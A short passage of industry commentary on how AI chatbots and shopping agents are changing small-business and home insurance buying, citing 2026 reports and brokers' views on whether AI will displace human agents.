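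AI may also change what human agents do before it replaces them. In *Small business insurance buyers now arrive pre-briefed by AI chatbots*, Davis (2026) reports that small business customers now often arrive after asking a chatbot about insurance. In *AI shopping agents are coming for personal lines. Is small commercial next?*, Snape (2026) reports that an analyst at the investment manager Conning thinks the simplest small business accounts could be vulnerable, but finds business owners reluctant to give up human advice. Most independent agents in the US already use AI at work, though few agencies have formally adopted it, according to Sellers (2026) in *Agents are using AI. Their agencies mostly aren't*.

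Shields believes brokers will gain more from faster paperwork than they lose to the few people who buy without them. Vullierme agrees that brokers' role in complex insurance is safe for now, but thinks AI could match buyers with insurers for any kind of risk within ten years. For home insurance, the first sign of this shift would be a clear rise in direct sales above the 7% or 8% that Shields gives.
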